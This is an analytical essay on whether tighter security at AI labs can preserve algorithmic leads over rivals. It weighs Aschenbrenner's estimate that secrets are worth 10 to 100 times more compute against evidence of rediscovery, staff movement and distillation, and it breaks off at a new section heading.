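# Whether tighter lab security can preserve algorithmic leads in AI

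## What an algorithmic lead is and how it is lost

An AI lab's lead over a rival is the time between when the lab reaches a capability and when the rival does. Part of that lead may come from money and chips, and part from knowing a better way to build the model. The lab has an algorithmic lead for as long as the rival lacks that knowledge.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that a growing share of this knowledge goes unpublished for commercial reasons. They add that labs probably neglect security for their methods even more than for their finished models. The benefit of better security depends on what kind of thing a method is and how many ways it can leak.

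### Compute, data and algorithms

The models at issue are mostly language models, which produce text or computer code one token (a piece about the size of a short word) at a time. Each model consists of billions of adjustable numbers. Training starts with arbitrary values and changes them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions of its training text.

Training an AI model takes compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation, which labs buy as specialized chips and the electricity to run them. A common approximation is six operations per adjustable number in the model per token of training text, so a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers trained on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²² operations. Data is the text, code and other material that the model learns from. Algorithms cover everything about how a lab uses the other two, including the model's internal structure,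 the rule for changing its numbers, the filtering of the data and the order of the training stages.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI models better or cheaper to train or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, uses nearly the same definition and counts both the idea and the working code. The most famous example is the transformer, the 2017 model architecture that today's language models are built on.

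An algorithmic insight can be small enough to state in one sentence. In 2020 a team at OpenAI published advice on how to spend a growing training budget, which favored larger models over more data. Two years later a team at DeepMind found that model and dataset should grow in equal proportion. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that this correction cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time. DeepMind chose to publish the finding. Otherwise it would have been an algorithmic secret, meaning an insight that its finder has not published.

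### Weights and insights

The model weights are the file of learned numbers produced by training. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model that same day. The file is large and only a few systems need to hold it, so a lab can tightly restrict access to it. Even the second of the five security levels in an earlier RAND framework for protecting weights requires keeping them on servers and never on laptops.

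Such a rule would not work for insights, which sit in code on many machines, in design documents and chat channels, and in the heads of researchers and the managers they have briefed. A bespoke training system may have tens of thousands of lines of code, which are hard to steal and harder to memorize, but a tuning trick may take only a few sentences to explain. Insights that are quick to explain can also be very valuable. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025 pointed out that something as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. A lab can reduce the number of people who know an insight only up to a point, because engineers can't apply a method they have never heard of.

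The thief's prize differs as well. Stolen weights are one finished model, which will look old in a year or two. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on, provided that the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train any. (The two overlap a little, because weights can reveal some of the methods that went into them.)

### Effective compute and the compute multiplier

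Researchers convert algorithmic insights into compute so they can compare them with each other and with hardware. Ho and colleagues call one algorithm twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. The better algorithm has a compute multiplier of two, meaning that a rival without the insight would need twice as much compute to match the result. A lab's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from its algorithms. A lab with 100 units of compute and a secret method with a multiplier of two has 200 units of effective compute. A rival with 200 units of actual compute can match that lab without learning the method.

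Dario Amodei, who heads the lab Anthropic, gives the same example in money in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay. Suppose a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40 percent of a set of coding tasks. With a multiplier of two, a $5 million run would produce a model with the same score. Amodei writes that every leading lab regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and occasionally of about 10. He also says that labs spend the savings on training smarter models, so a lab that finds a multiplier of two will normally still spend the full $10 million and get a better model.

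Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. The central estimate is equivalent to a little under a threefold gain in efficiency each year. But most of the methods behind this trend were public, so they gave no developer a lead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) therefore splits a model's efficiency into progress shared by the whole field and an advantage specific to its developer, each expressed as a multiplier on effective compute. Secrecy could protect only the developer-specific advantage.

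The multiplier is a crude measure because it can change with the amount of compute used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines it as a function of compute. If an old method A reaches a certain performance with compute C, and a new method A′ reaches the same performance with C/f(C), then the multiplier at that scale is f(C). In the paper's experiments, transformers were about 8 times as efficient as the design they replaced at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The paper extrapolates to about 77 times at the training budgets of 2017. Most of the smaller improvements it tested showed no such growth. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the 77-fold figure comes from extending a fitted curve.

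Gains from separate methods also don't simply multiply when the methods are combined. The individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiply to 21.7x, but the methods together gave 7.9x.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, also criticizes effective compute for combining two kinds of progress, making an existing capability cheaper and reaching a new one. It still uses the concept, partly because major labs use it in their planning. That seems right, as long as readers don't take "worth ten times the compute" to be a fixed property of a secret. A method that is worth a factor of ten to a lab with a very large budget may be worth much less to a small rival that steals it.

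### Reasoning models

One recent insight, the reasoning model, comes up often in arguments about secrecy. This is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It first writes a long series of intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which can include checks and fresh starts. OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025.

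Training such a model takes two stages. The lab first trains an ordinary language model on text, mostly from the internet. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics exercise or a coding task, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to write out the reasoning. Amodei reports that this second stage greatly improves performance on mathematics, coding competitions and similar problems, and that at the start of 2025 raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

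### Five routes from leader to follower

Diffusion is the spread of insights from a leader to its followers by any route. The five routes are theft, staff who move or talk, publication, copying from a released product, and independent rediscovery.

Theft includes hackers breaking into a lab's systems and insiders passing information to outsiders, even if they were authorized to see it. An intelligence service can bribe an employee or get its own candidate hired. Some insights are so short that a thief may not need to move a large file past the lab's alarms, because a photograph of a screen or a recording of a meeting can be enough. Security is meant to address all of these threats. Access controls, vetting and monitoring can make theft slower, more expensive and easier to detect, though how well they work against a determined state is a separate question.

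Staff can also carry insights out without stealing anything. When researchers change employers, they bring their experience with them, including their memory of which approaches wasted six months. Economists have studied this in other industries as "learning by hiring". *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) draws on that work and treats the movement of workers as a central way for tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down, to travel between organizations. Researchers also share insights in conversation, at parties or in the questions after a conference paper. A lab can limit some of this by training staff in what not to say, holding leavers to nondisclosure agreements, and using compartmentalization, which gives each person only the knowledge needed for the job, but it can't erase what former employees remember.

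Of the ways a lab can lose an algorithmic lead, it has the most direct control over publication, because it can choose not to publish. For years labs chose to publish. The transformer was introduced in a paper, and so was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their behavior. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues remark that anyone who had obtained the second technique before its publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. However, a lab can't stop another lab from discovering the same technique and publishing it, which makes it available to everyone.

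A rival can copy from a released product without any access to the lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of a concept that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. A rival can also copy a capability through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rival sends the stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for everyday use. Distilling a competitor's model can transfer a good part of its skill without revealing the method that produced it.

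Guarding code and offices does not stop rivals from learning from a model's outputs, because the lab provides those outputs to its customers. The lab can make the outputs less informative, as OpenAI did with o1 by hiding the chain of thought from users. It can also cut off accounts that query the model in bulk, but it would have to stop selling the model to prevent this learning entirely.

The remaining way to lose a lead is independent rediscovery, in which a rival finds the same insight through its own research, and tighter security at the leader's lab does not affect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an insight's "shelf life" ends when somebody else finds it or something better makes it obsolete, which they think can take anything from weeks to years. The leader's success may itself speed up rediscovery, since a rival who has seen a capability at work knows that the search for it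 is worth funding. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) starts from the observation that a demonstrated capability tends to become cheaper to reproduce as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads.

In practice, rivals combine these routes. A rival might study a product, hire one of the people who built it and then run its own experiments, and afterwards even the rival may be unable to tell which of the three mattered. This makes the evidence on leads hard to interpret, because a short gap between two labs looks much the same whether the follower stole the idea or came up with it independently.

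The main question is how much longer a lead lasts if a lab does everything it can to prevent leaks through theft, staff and its own publications, while copying and rediscovery continue as before. The other is which secrets are important enough that the extra time justifies these measures.

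## The argument that algorithmic secrets are worth ten to a hundred times more compute

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means AI that could do the whole job of an AI researcher, and he thought it plausible by 2027. In the short run, he worried less about stolen model weights than about stolen methods, because the labs were already inventing the methods for AGI. He wrote that keeping those methods from China could easily be worth as much to American labs as having 10 to 100 times more compute.

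The estimate depends on the claims that algorithms improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, that leading labs have stopped publishing their improvements, and that American labs would be years ahead of Chinese ones if nothing leaked. If so, good security could protect that lead while it builds up.

### From half an order of magnitude to a factor of 100

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of the series, Aschenbrenner bases his rate of algorithmic progress on two studies. One found that the compute needed to classify images at a fixed accuracy fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. The other, the language-model study by Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every eight months, which is nearly the same rate. He expects further gains of one to three orders of magnitude between OpenAI's release of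 GPT-4 in March 2023 and the end of 2027, with a best guess of two.

Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how a yearly rate of progress becomes a lead, but it follows from compounding the rate. At half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2x, the gains reach 10x after two years and 100x after four. The secrets are therefore worth 10x only if a rival misses two years of progress, and 100x only if it misses four. On his best guess, four years of progress is everything the field would discover between GPT-4 and the end of 2027.

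A rival that finds or obtains some of the insights falls behind more slowly. If algorithms improve by r orders of magnitude a year and the rival misses a share w of that progress for T years, the leader's advantage is a multiplier of 10^(r × w × T). With r at one half:

| Share of progress the rival misses | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10x | 100x |
| Half | 3.2x | 10x |
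| A quarter | 1.8x | 3.2x |

The factor of 100 therefore requires four years of complete secrecy and a rival that discovers nothing.

The rate of half an order of magnitude a year leaves out what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", techniques that get more out of a finished model, such as letting it reason step by step or use a web browser. He finds these gains hard to put on the same scale but judges them roughly as large as the efficiency gains. Counting them would double the rate, so 10x would take one year and 100x would take two. But most of his examples were already public in 2024, and customers can see many such techniques at work in the product.

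In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei gave a figure between the two, estimating that the cost of a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 10x advantage equals about 20 months of progress, and a 100x advantage about 40. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at helping build their successors. If he is right, a month of withheld research is worth more now than when Aschenbrenner wrote.

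A tenfold advantage also rarely comes from one secret. Amodei's typical multiplier is about 1.2. Reaching 10x takes 13 multipliers of that size, or four multipliers of 2. It would probably take more, since Gundlach and colleagues found that gains from separate methods shrink when a lab combines them. Losing one of 13 small secrets reduces the lead only slightly, but security has to cover all of them, and a rival can acquire them one at a time.

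### Published progress and hidden progress

Aschenbrenner writes that until about 2022, labs published nearly everything, including the transformer and DeepMind's correction on how to balance model and dataset size. He says this openness let small companies and free models stay close to the leaders. The leading labs have since largely stopped publishing such work, and he thinks almost all frontier progress now happens inside them, with universities contributing surprisingly little. He therefore expected developers to diverge.

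The half-order-of-magnitude trend, however, mostly reflects methods that were public. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the language-model estimate misses some recent gains because labs had stopped releasing them. The trend doesn't show whether a closed lab would improve more slowly, because it has to make more of the discoveries itself, or faster, because it spends far more on research than anyone did in 2015.

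He uses prices as evidence for the hidden part. In the year after GPT-4's release, OpenAI cut the price of a model of that level about sixfold for input text and fourfold for output text. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which he rates as equal to GPT-4 or slightly below it, cost 85 times less than the original GPT-4 for input and 57 times less for output. He concedes that these prices reflect the cost of running a model and may be weak evidence about the cost of training one. They also depend on chips and profit margins. Even taken at face value, they don't show a lead, because prices fell at two competing companies at about the same time, probably because both had found similar savings.

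Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger on what he calls the data wall. The labs were running out of text to train on. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web holds about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Repeating the same text helps only for a while. A lab stuck at this point could buy more chips and still not get a better model, so no amount of compute could replace a method for getting past the wall. He compares such a method to the second stage of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first imitated human Go games and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He expected the equivalent for language models to come from reinforcement learning, self-play or synthetic data (training text that models write), and its inventors to keep it secret.

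He got the direction right, and OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 three months later, but it did not have the method to itself for long. In his Council on Foreign Relations interview, Amodei said that reasoning models reduced the need for new data, that OpenAI had them first, and that Anthropic had since made innovations of its own, all within about six months. Anthropic had no more right to OpenAI's code than a Chinese lab did. But it was in the same city, where researchers change employers and talk to each other, so this case doesn't prove that Anthropic worked everything out independently.

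Aschenbrenner mostly treats "American labs" as one owner with one stock of secrets. Once several companies know a method, though, all of them have to protect it. If three companies know it, China can get it from any of them, so strict security at only two protects very little. A company that tightens security while its competitors don't may slow its own work and still lose the secret.

### Years ahead by default

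The claim that American labs would be years ahead rests on their talent and track record. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later essay in the series, Aschenbrenner writes that Western labs made all the key breakthroughs of recent years, and that the best Chinese models matched only the second tier of American ones. The Chinese model Yi-34B seemed to him to have essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. Another, Yi-Large, reached GPT-4's level more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4.

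A delay of a little over a year is already shorter than "years", even though OpenAI had not published how it trained GPT-4. Aschenbrenner could answer that poor security kept the delay short, which is hard to refute, but the same essay gives a reason to doubt it. Some people argue that stolen algorithms would be of little use to China without tacit knowledge. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese labs already know how to run large, delicate training runs, and that the rest is a recipe somebody could pass on in a one-hour call. If Chinese engineers are that capable, they can also run their own experiments and find some of the recipe themselves.

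The gap has narrowed since. According to *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in 2026 by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. At Aschenbrenner's own growth rates, half an order of magnitude a year from compute and the same from algorithms, that delay equals a factor of about 3.5 in effective compute. Because this factor includes both hardware and methods, it is too small to contain an algorithmic advantage of 10x. Test scores may make the follower look closer than it is, especially if it trains on the leader's outputs, and a later section examines how well such gaps measure a lead. Still, two years after the essays came out, the advantage that Aschenbrenner expected by default has not appeared, either because rivals have found or copied most of it or because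 it was never that large.

### The comparison with chip export controls

Aschenbrenner compared his estimate of 10x to 100x with the effect of American export controls, which bar Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips. He estimated that the controls raised the cost of compute perhaps threefold, and complained in *Situational Awareness* that the United States was imposing huge costs on its own investors to achieve that increase while leaking algorithmic secrets worth as much.

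The threefold figure comes from chip prices in 2024. Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and performed like Nvidia's older A100. Nvidia's H100 was about three times as fast as an A100 and cost $20,000 to $25,000. A Chinese lab that bought Huawei chips therefore paid two to three times as much for the same compute. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner adds that the effect on the whole budget would be smaller, because a data center also needs buildings, power and networking.

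This is a price per unit, which matters only if China can buy as many units as it wants. Aschenbrenner said that how many chips China could make was a critical open question. By late 2026, quantity looked like a tighter limit than price. 80,000 Hours put American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Export controls explain only part of that ratio, since American companies also have far more money to spend. But the 2024 comparison used the highest possible value for secrecy and a low estimate of the chip handicap, so it probably overstates the importance of secrets relative to chips.

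Amodei weighs algorithmic secrets and compute differently. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that in 2026 he called a ban on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China the most efficient way to stop it from building more powerful models than the United States. He also demanded a crackdown on large-scale distillation. In his account, better algorithms don't remove the need for chips, because a lab with a given method still gets a better model from more compute.

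### Whether labs can keep a secret

Aschenbrenner described lab security in 2024 as close to nonexistent. He said thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and some talked about them at parties. He still thought labs could protect the secrets. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* that probably only dozens of people at a lab need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, and that a lab can vet and monitor that many people closely.

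In the same sentence he allows that more people may need to know the basic idea. This exception is serious because, if a method can be explained in his one-hour call, the larger group can give away most of its value. His plan to guard a few dozen people therefore suits complicated training systems much better than simple tricks.

His evidence that companies can keep such secrets comes from quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to buy and sell securities. Several people told him that in an hour's conversation they could tell a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's advantage. Yet the firms keep their secrets and continue to make money.

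This is hearsay, though plausible, and the two industries differ in important ways. Trading firms commonly pay people who leave to stay out of the industry for months or longer. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trading firms also don't need to sell the public a product that shows what their methods can do. Their continued profits don't show how long any one secret lasts, since a firm could stay just as profitable by finding new strategies as fast as the old ones leak. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a company can stop a good deal of casual leakage if it wants to.

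Aschenbrenner presents such practices as enough to stop ordinary industrial espionage, but thinks only a government-backed effort could withstand a full Chinese campaign. The measures he lists for that effort include data centers cut off from outside networks, research conducted entirely in secure rooms, security clearances and less freedom for staff to leave. He hoped that China had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, which would give the labs a few years to strengthen their defenses as the spying intensified.

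### The price in speed

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that security slows research, but argues that American labs would do better to keep a lead while moving at 90 percent of full speed than to move at full speed and have everything stolen. A leader at 90 percent speed gains 0.45 orders of magnitude a year. After two years, it has an advantage of about 8x over a rival that learns nothing, compared with 10x at full speed. If the rival steals everything immediately, the leader has no advantage at any speed.

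He also sees a collective-action problem. A 10 percent slowdown may hurt a lab that accepts it alone, even if the country would gain if all labs accepted it. He expects the government to impose strict security eventually, so labs that start early can adjust gradually and avoid a much more painful change at the worst moment.

Aschenbrenner's reasoning holds for the two extremes he compares. Real labs fall somewhere in between, because their rivals steal some secrets and find others on their own. For these labs, the answer depends on how many months security adds to their lead and how many it takes away by slowing their research, which a later section works out. Aschenbrenner also did not measure the 10 percent slowdown, which he offered as an illustration for security in general. A lab that moved its whole research staff into secure rooms and divided them into groups that may not talk to each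 other would probably lose more than a tenth of its speed.

### The graphite measurement

Aschenbrenner uses the atomic bomb as a precedent, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. In the fall of 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got a low figure, which meant graphite would work. Leo Szilard urged him not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed.

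Early in 1941 Walther Bothe made the same kind of measurement in Heidelberg and got a figure that was too high. The German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner concludes that Fermi's silence kept the Germans from noticing their mistake, and that the mistake doomed their program.

Mark Walker, who wrote a standard history of the German project, reports that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognized that impurities such as boron could explain Bothe's bad result. Army officials then judged that pure enough graphite would cost too much, and they expected to get heavy water from occupied Norway. In 1942 the army concluded that nuclear weapons would not decide the war and declined to expand the project to an industrial scale. Bothe's error may have contributed to the choice of heavy water, but it is doubtful that one unpublished measurement decided the outcome.

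Even in Rhodes's version, the Germans had already thought of graphite and tested it themselves. Fermi's secret would have given them a reason to distrust their failed experiment. AI labs hold many secrets of this kind, since knowing that an approach works after others have given up on it can save a year. But secrecy protects such a lead only until a rival repeats the experiment properly, and many more groups train language models today than measured graphite in 1941.

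Fermi protected his result by not publishing it, as the leading AI labs already do with theirs. Stopping spies with walls and guards is a different problem, and the precedent from the same war is less encouraging. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner wants the lead mainly for safety and military advantage. He expects AGI to automate AI research and so cause an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly build far more capable successors. This would be the most dangerous period, and a country only one or two months ahead of its rival would have to race through it. A lead of one or two years would let it pause for, say, six months to check that it could still control its systems. He also argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that China would accept an agreement on safety rules once it saw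 it could not win.

A lead lets a lab slow down, but the lab may instead use the time to pursue profit or military power, since each month is valuable for those for the same reason it is valuable for safety. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises a related objection to Amodei's writing on China, asking which capabilities count as a lead and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when energy, manufacturing and logistics also matter. Part of Aschenbrenner's answer is that superintelligent systems would soon improve all of those. Someone who doubts the intelligence explosion has much less reason to make sacrifices for a two-year lead.

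Amodei now wants extra time too, but he would gain it by having the leader slow itself down rather than by keeping the follower back, as Aschenbrenner wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if labs spent it on making their systems safe. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He says the United States can pace itself without losing its lead, which is easier to believe if a Chinese lab can't use the pause to collect what American labs have already found.

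### The forecast of a leak by mid-2026

Amodei repeated Aschenbrenner's warning in his Council on Foreign Relations interview. He said of algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", that people were surely trying to steal them, and that "they may be succeeding". He asked the government to help. A secret worth $100 million is much less than a tenfold lead, because a lab that spends $1 billion on a training run would save that much with an efficiency gain of 10 percent.

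In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 with a security forecast by Romeo Dean, Chinese spies steadily steal algorithmic secrets from the leading American lab, a few at a time, before they mount a larger operation to steal its weights. A few months later, Arnold (2025) proposed in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the government classify the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets and leave low-risk models unregulated.

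None of these statements adds a measurement of what the secrets are worth. But in June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that within 12 to 24 months American labs would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI and leak them to the Chinese government. That period ended in June 2026.

The most obvious candidate for such a breakthrough is the training of reasoning models. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 seven months after the forecast, more than a year before the forecast's deadline. But Aschenbrenner predicted a leak, and R1's existence doesn't establish that one occurred. In March 2025 Amodei described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company able to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

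NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China* reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged in 2026 that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own K3. Such copying from a product would be a loss for Anthropic, but neither background checks nor secure rooms would have prevented it. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it.

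A successful theft of methods might never become public, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that none occurred. But without a confirmed leak, there is less support for Aschenbrenner's larger claim that failing to protect algorithmic secrets was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. China has stayed competitive, and its labs had at least two other ways to do so, using the outputs of American models and doing their own research.

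## The argument that rivals will find the same ideas anyway

If Chinese labs can do their own research, even perfect security won't stop them from finding what American labs have found. People who expect this to happen quickly point out that rival labs read the same papers, recruit people with the same training and build the same kind of model from much the same text. The labs run into the same obstacles at about the same time, and usually only a few remedies look promising. When training text was running short in 2024, the obvious candidates were reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and Aschenbrenner named both in public. If several well-funded teams try the same few things, a second success should follow soon after the first, and a secret helps its owner only during the time between them.

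### Inventions with more than one inventor

People noticed this pattern long before AI. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes the writer Brian Potter on this and similar cases. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

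In 1922 the Columbia University sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) describes how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men each claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have electrified the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railroad wasn't inevitable once railroads and electric motors existed. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know it in advance, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor.

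In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, the sociologist Merton (1961) proposed that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning discoveries made more than once. On this view, discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog, recounts his example of Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who left many findings unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. The theory of multiple discovery is itself a multiple because, according to Merton (1963), scientists, historians, lawyers and Marxists had been drawing attention to multiples for a century and a half.

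These studies have a selection problem. Ogburn and Thomas collected inventions with several inventors and did not count those with only one, so their list doesn't show how likely a given discovery is to be made twice. The problem is worse for secrets, because if someone finds a method, keeps it quiet and nobody finds it again, historians usually have nothing to record. The list also treats rather different machines as one invention whenever they share a name like "steamboat". Merton's version is hard to test, because he can explain any discovery that nobody repeated by saying that its publication gave others a reason to stop looking.

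Measuring how long a secret lasts takes cases in which an archive later reveals the date of the first discovery, which a list of independent discoveries doesn't provide. Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it 46 years later, in 1827. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out an encryption method in 1973, and three MIT researchers published it as RSA four years later. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, when the method was already in use all over the world. Hardly anyone was experimenting with electric currents in 1781, before the battery existed, whereas university researchers had taken up cryptography by the mid-1970s. Two cases are too few to give an average, but they suggest that how long a secret lasts depends heavily on how many people are searching, and far more people work on AI today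 than worked in either field then.

### Who makes the argument about AI

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, February 2025) asks what governments could regulate if larger training runs stopped being the main source of progress. Caputo, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers restricting algorithmic breakthroughs and concludes that this "would be unlikely to work for very long". Officials would struggle to know which ideas to restrict, and researchers would have to register potential breakthroughs with the government. Researchers elsewhere have also reproduced advances from very little information, and he points to DeepSeek's reasoning model, which followed OpenAI's within months.

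The closest precedent Caputo discusses is the American "born secret" rule, under which the government treats certain information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. He takes it as proof that a state can restrict ideas in some circumstances, though he doubts such rules hold up over time. He would allow them in a few extremely dangerous areas.

Much of his case concerns laws that bind everyone. A lab that secures its own code doesn't restrict what outsiders may think about, so his worries about abuse and stifled research apply to it only weakly. His point about rivals reproducing breakthroughs does apply, but he combines it with the claim that information about breakthroughs leaks quickly, and better security would help only against the leaks.

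In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues against dropping safety rules to win an AI race. He gives several reasons why leads last months rather than years. He thinks the most important may be that computing efficiency keeps improving, which lets followers match leaders with far fewer resources. He also points to open releases, security breaches and people changing jobs. Trade-secret law and nondisclosure agreements can protect specific confidential information, but they don't stop researchers from using their general skill and experience at the next lab, including their sense of which methods are worth trying.

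Abiri cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs within the past year, and a count in which 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds. Neither figure measures how much knowledge moved. The survey covers far more people than the few who know a leading lab's methods, and the count shows where researchers studied, not whether they took a method to China. His legal point is sound, though, and it makes leaking harder to distinguish from rediscovery, because a new employee who reveals nothing confidential can still steer a rival's experiments in the right direction.

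Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to AGI, write that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. Janet Egan, Paul Scharre and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that the United States must develop breakthrough capabilities itself and that policy can maintain its lead. These positions are compatible, because a follower may have the easier job and still arrive too late if the leader can do something decisive with a head start of a few months.

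Even a rival that rediscovers every idea may remain behind for lack of chips. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note that cheaper open models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. They then compare a developer whose spending stays flat with one whose spending grows exponentially, assuming that both get every improvement in algorithms and hardware. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. They expect the bigger spender to stay ahead on, for example, the length of the tasks that a model can complete.

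The rediscovery argument's first premise, that rivals share a starting point, is a weak point. Ogburn and Thomas argued that a discovery becomes inevitable only once its preconditions are in place. As long as labs published, everyone had the preconditions for the next discovery, but a lab that builds one unpublished method on another may reach a point where outsiders lack several preconditions at once. The delay before outsiders catch up should then grow with each further step. Some capable developers slow this growth by still publishing detailed accounts of how they train their models, which adds to shared knowledge. Closed labs' products also slow it by showing everyone else which capabilities are possible.

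### A compact idea

No study has measured how long rivals take to rediscover different kinds of secrets. But what is known about how labs search suggests that they would rediscover a compact idea fastest, then knowledge of what fails, then a collection of many small gains, and last a method whose benefit appears only at large scale.

Rivals find a compact idea fastest when a product has already shown that it works, because the search is then narrow and each attempt can be fairly cheap. Such an idea can still be very valuable. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in compute for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, although reasoning models cost much more to run. That one idea was therefore worth about as much as the low end of Aschenbrenner's estimate for all the secrets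 together, yet other labs had working versions within months. High value doesn't make an idea hard to find, and it probably draws more people into the search.

A lead based on a compact idea may last much longer if rivals have no reason to look for the idea. The correction to OpenAI's 2020 advice on balancing model size against data took two years to appear. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues summarize, the original experiments used models that were too small, left some parameters out of the count and fixed a training setting that should have varied. Nobody outside the labs knows whether any lab noticed the error in 2020 and kept quiet, but one that did could have benefited for up to two years, because its products would not have revealed the correction.

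Compact ideas are the best secrets for a rival short of compute to target, because it can often test them on small models and doesn't need a large engineering staff to use them.

### Knowledge of what fails

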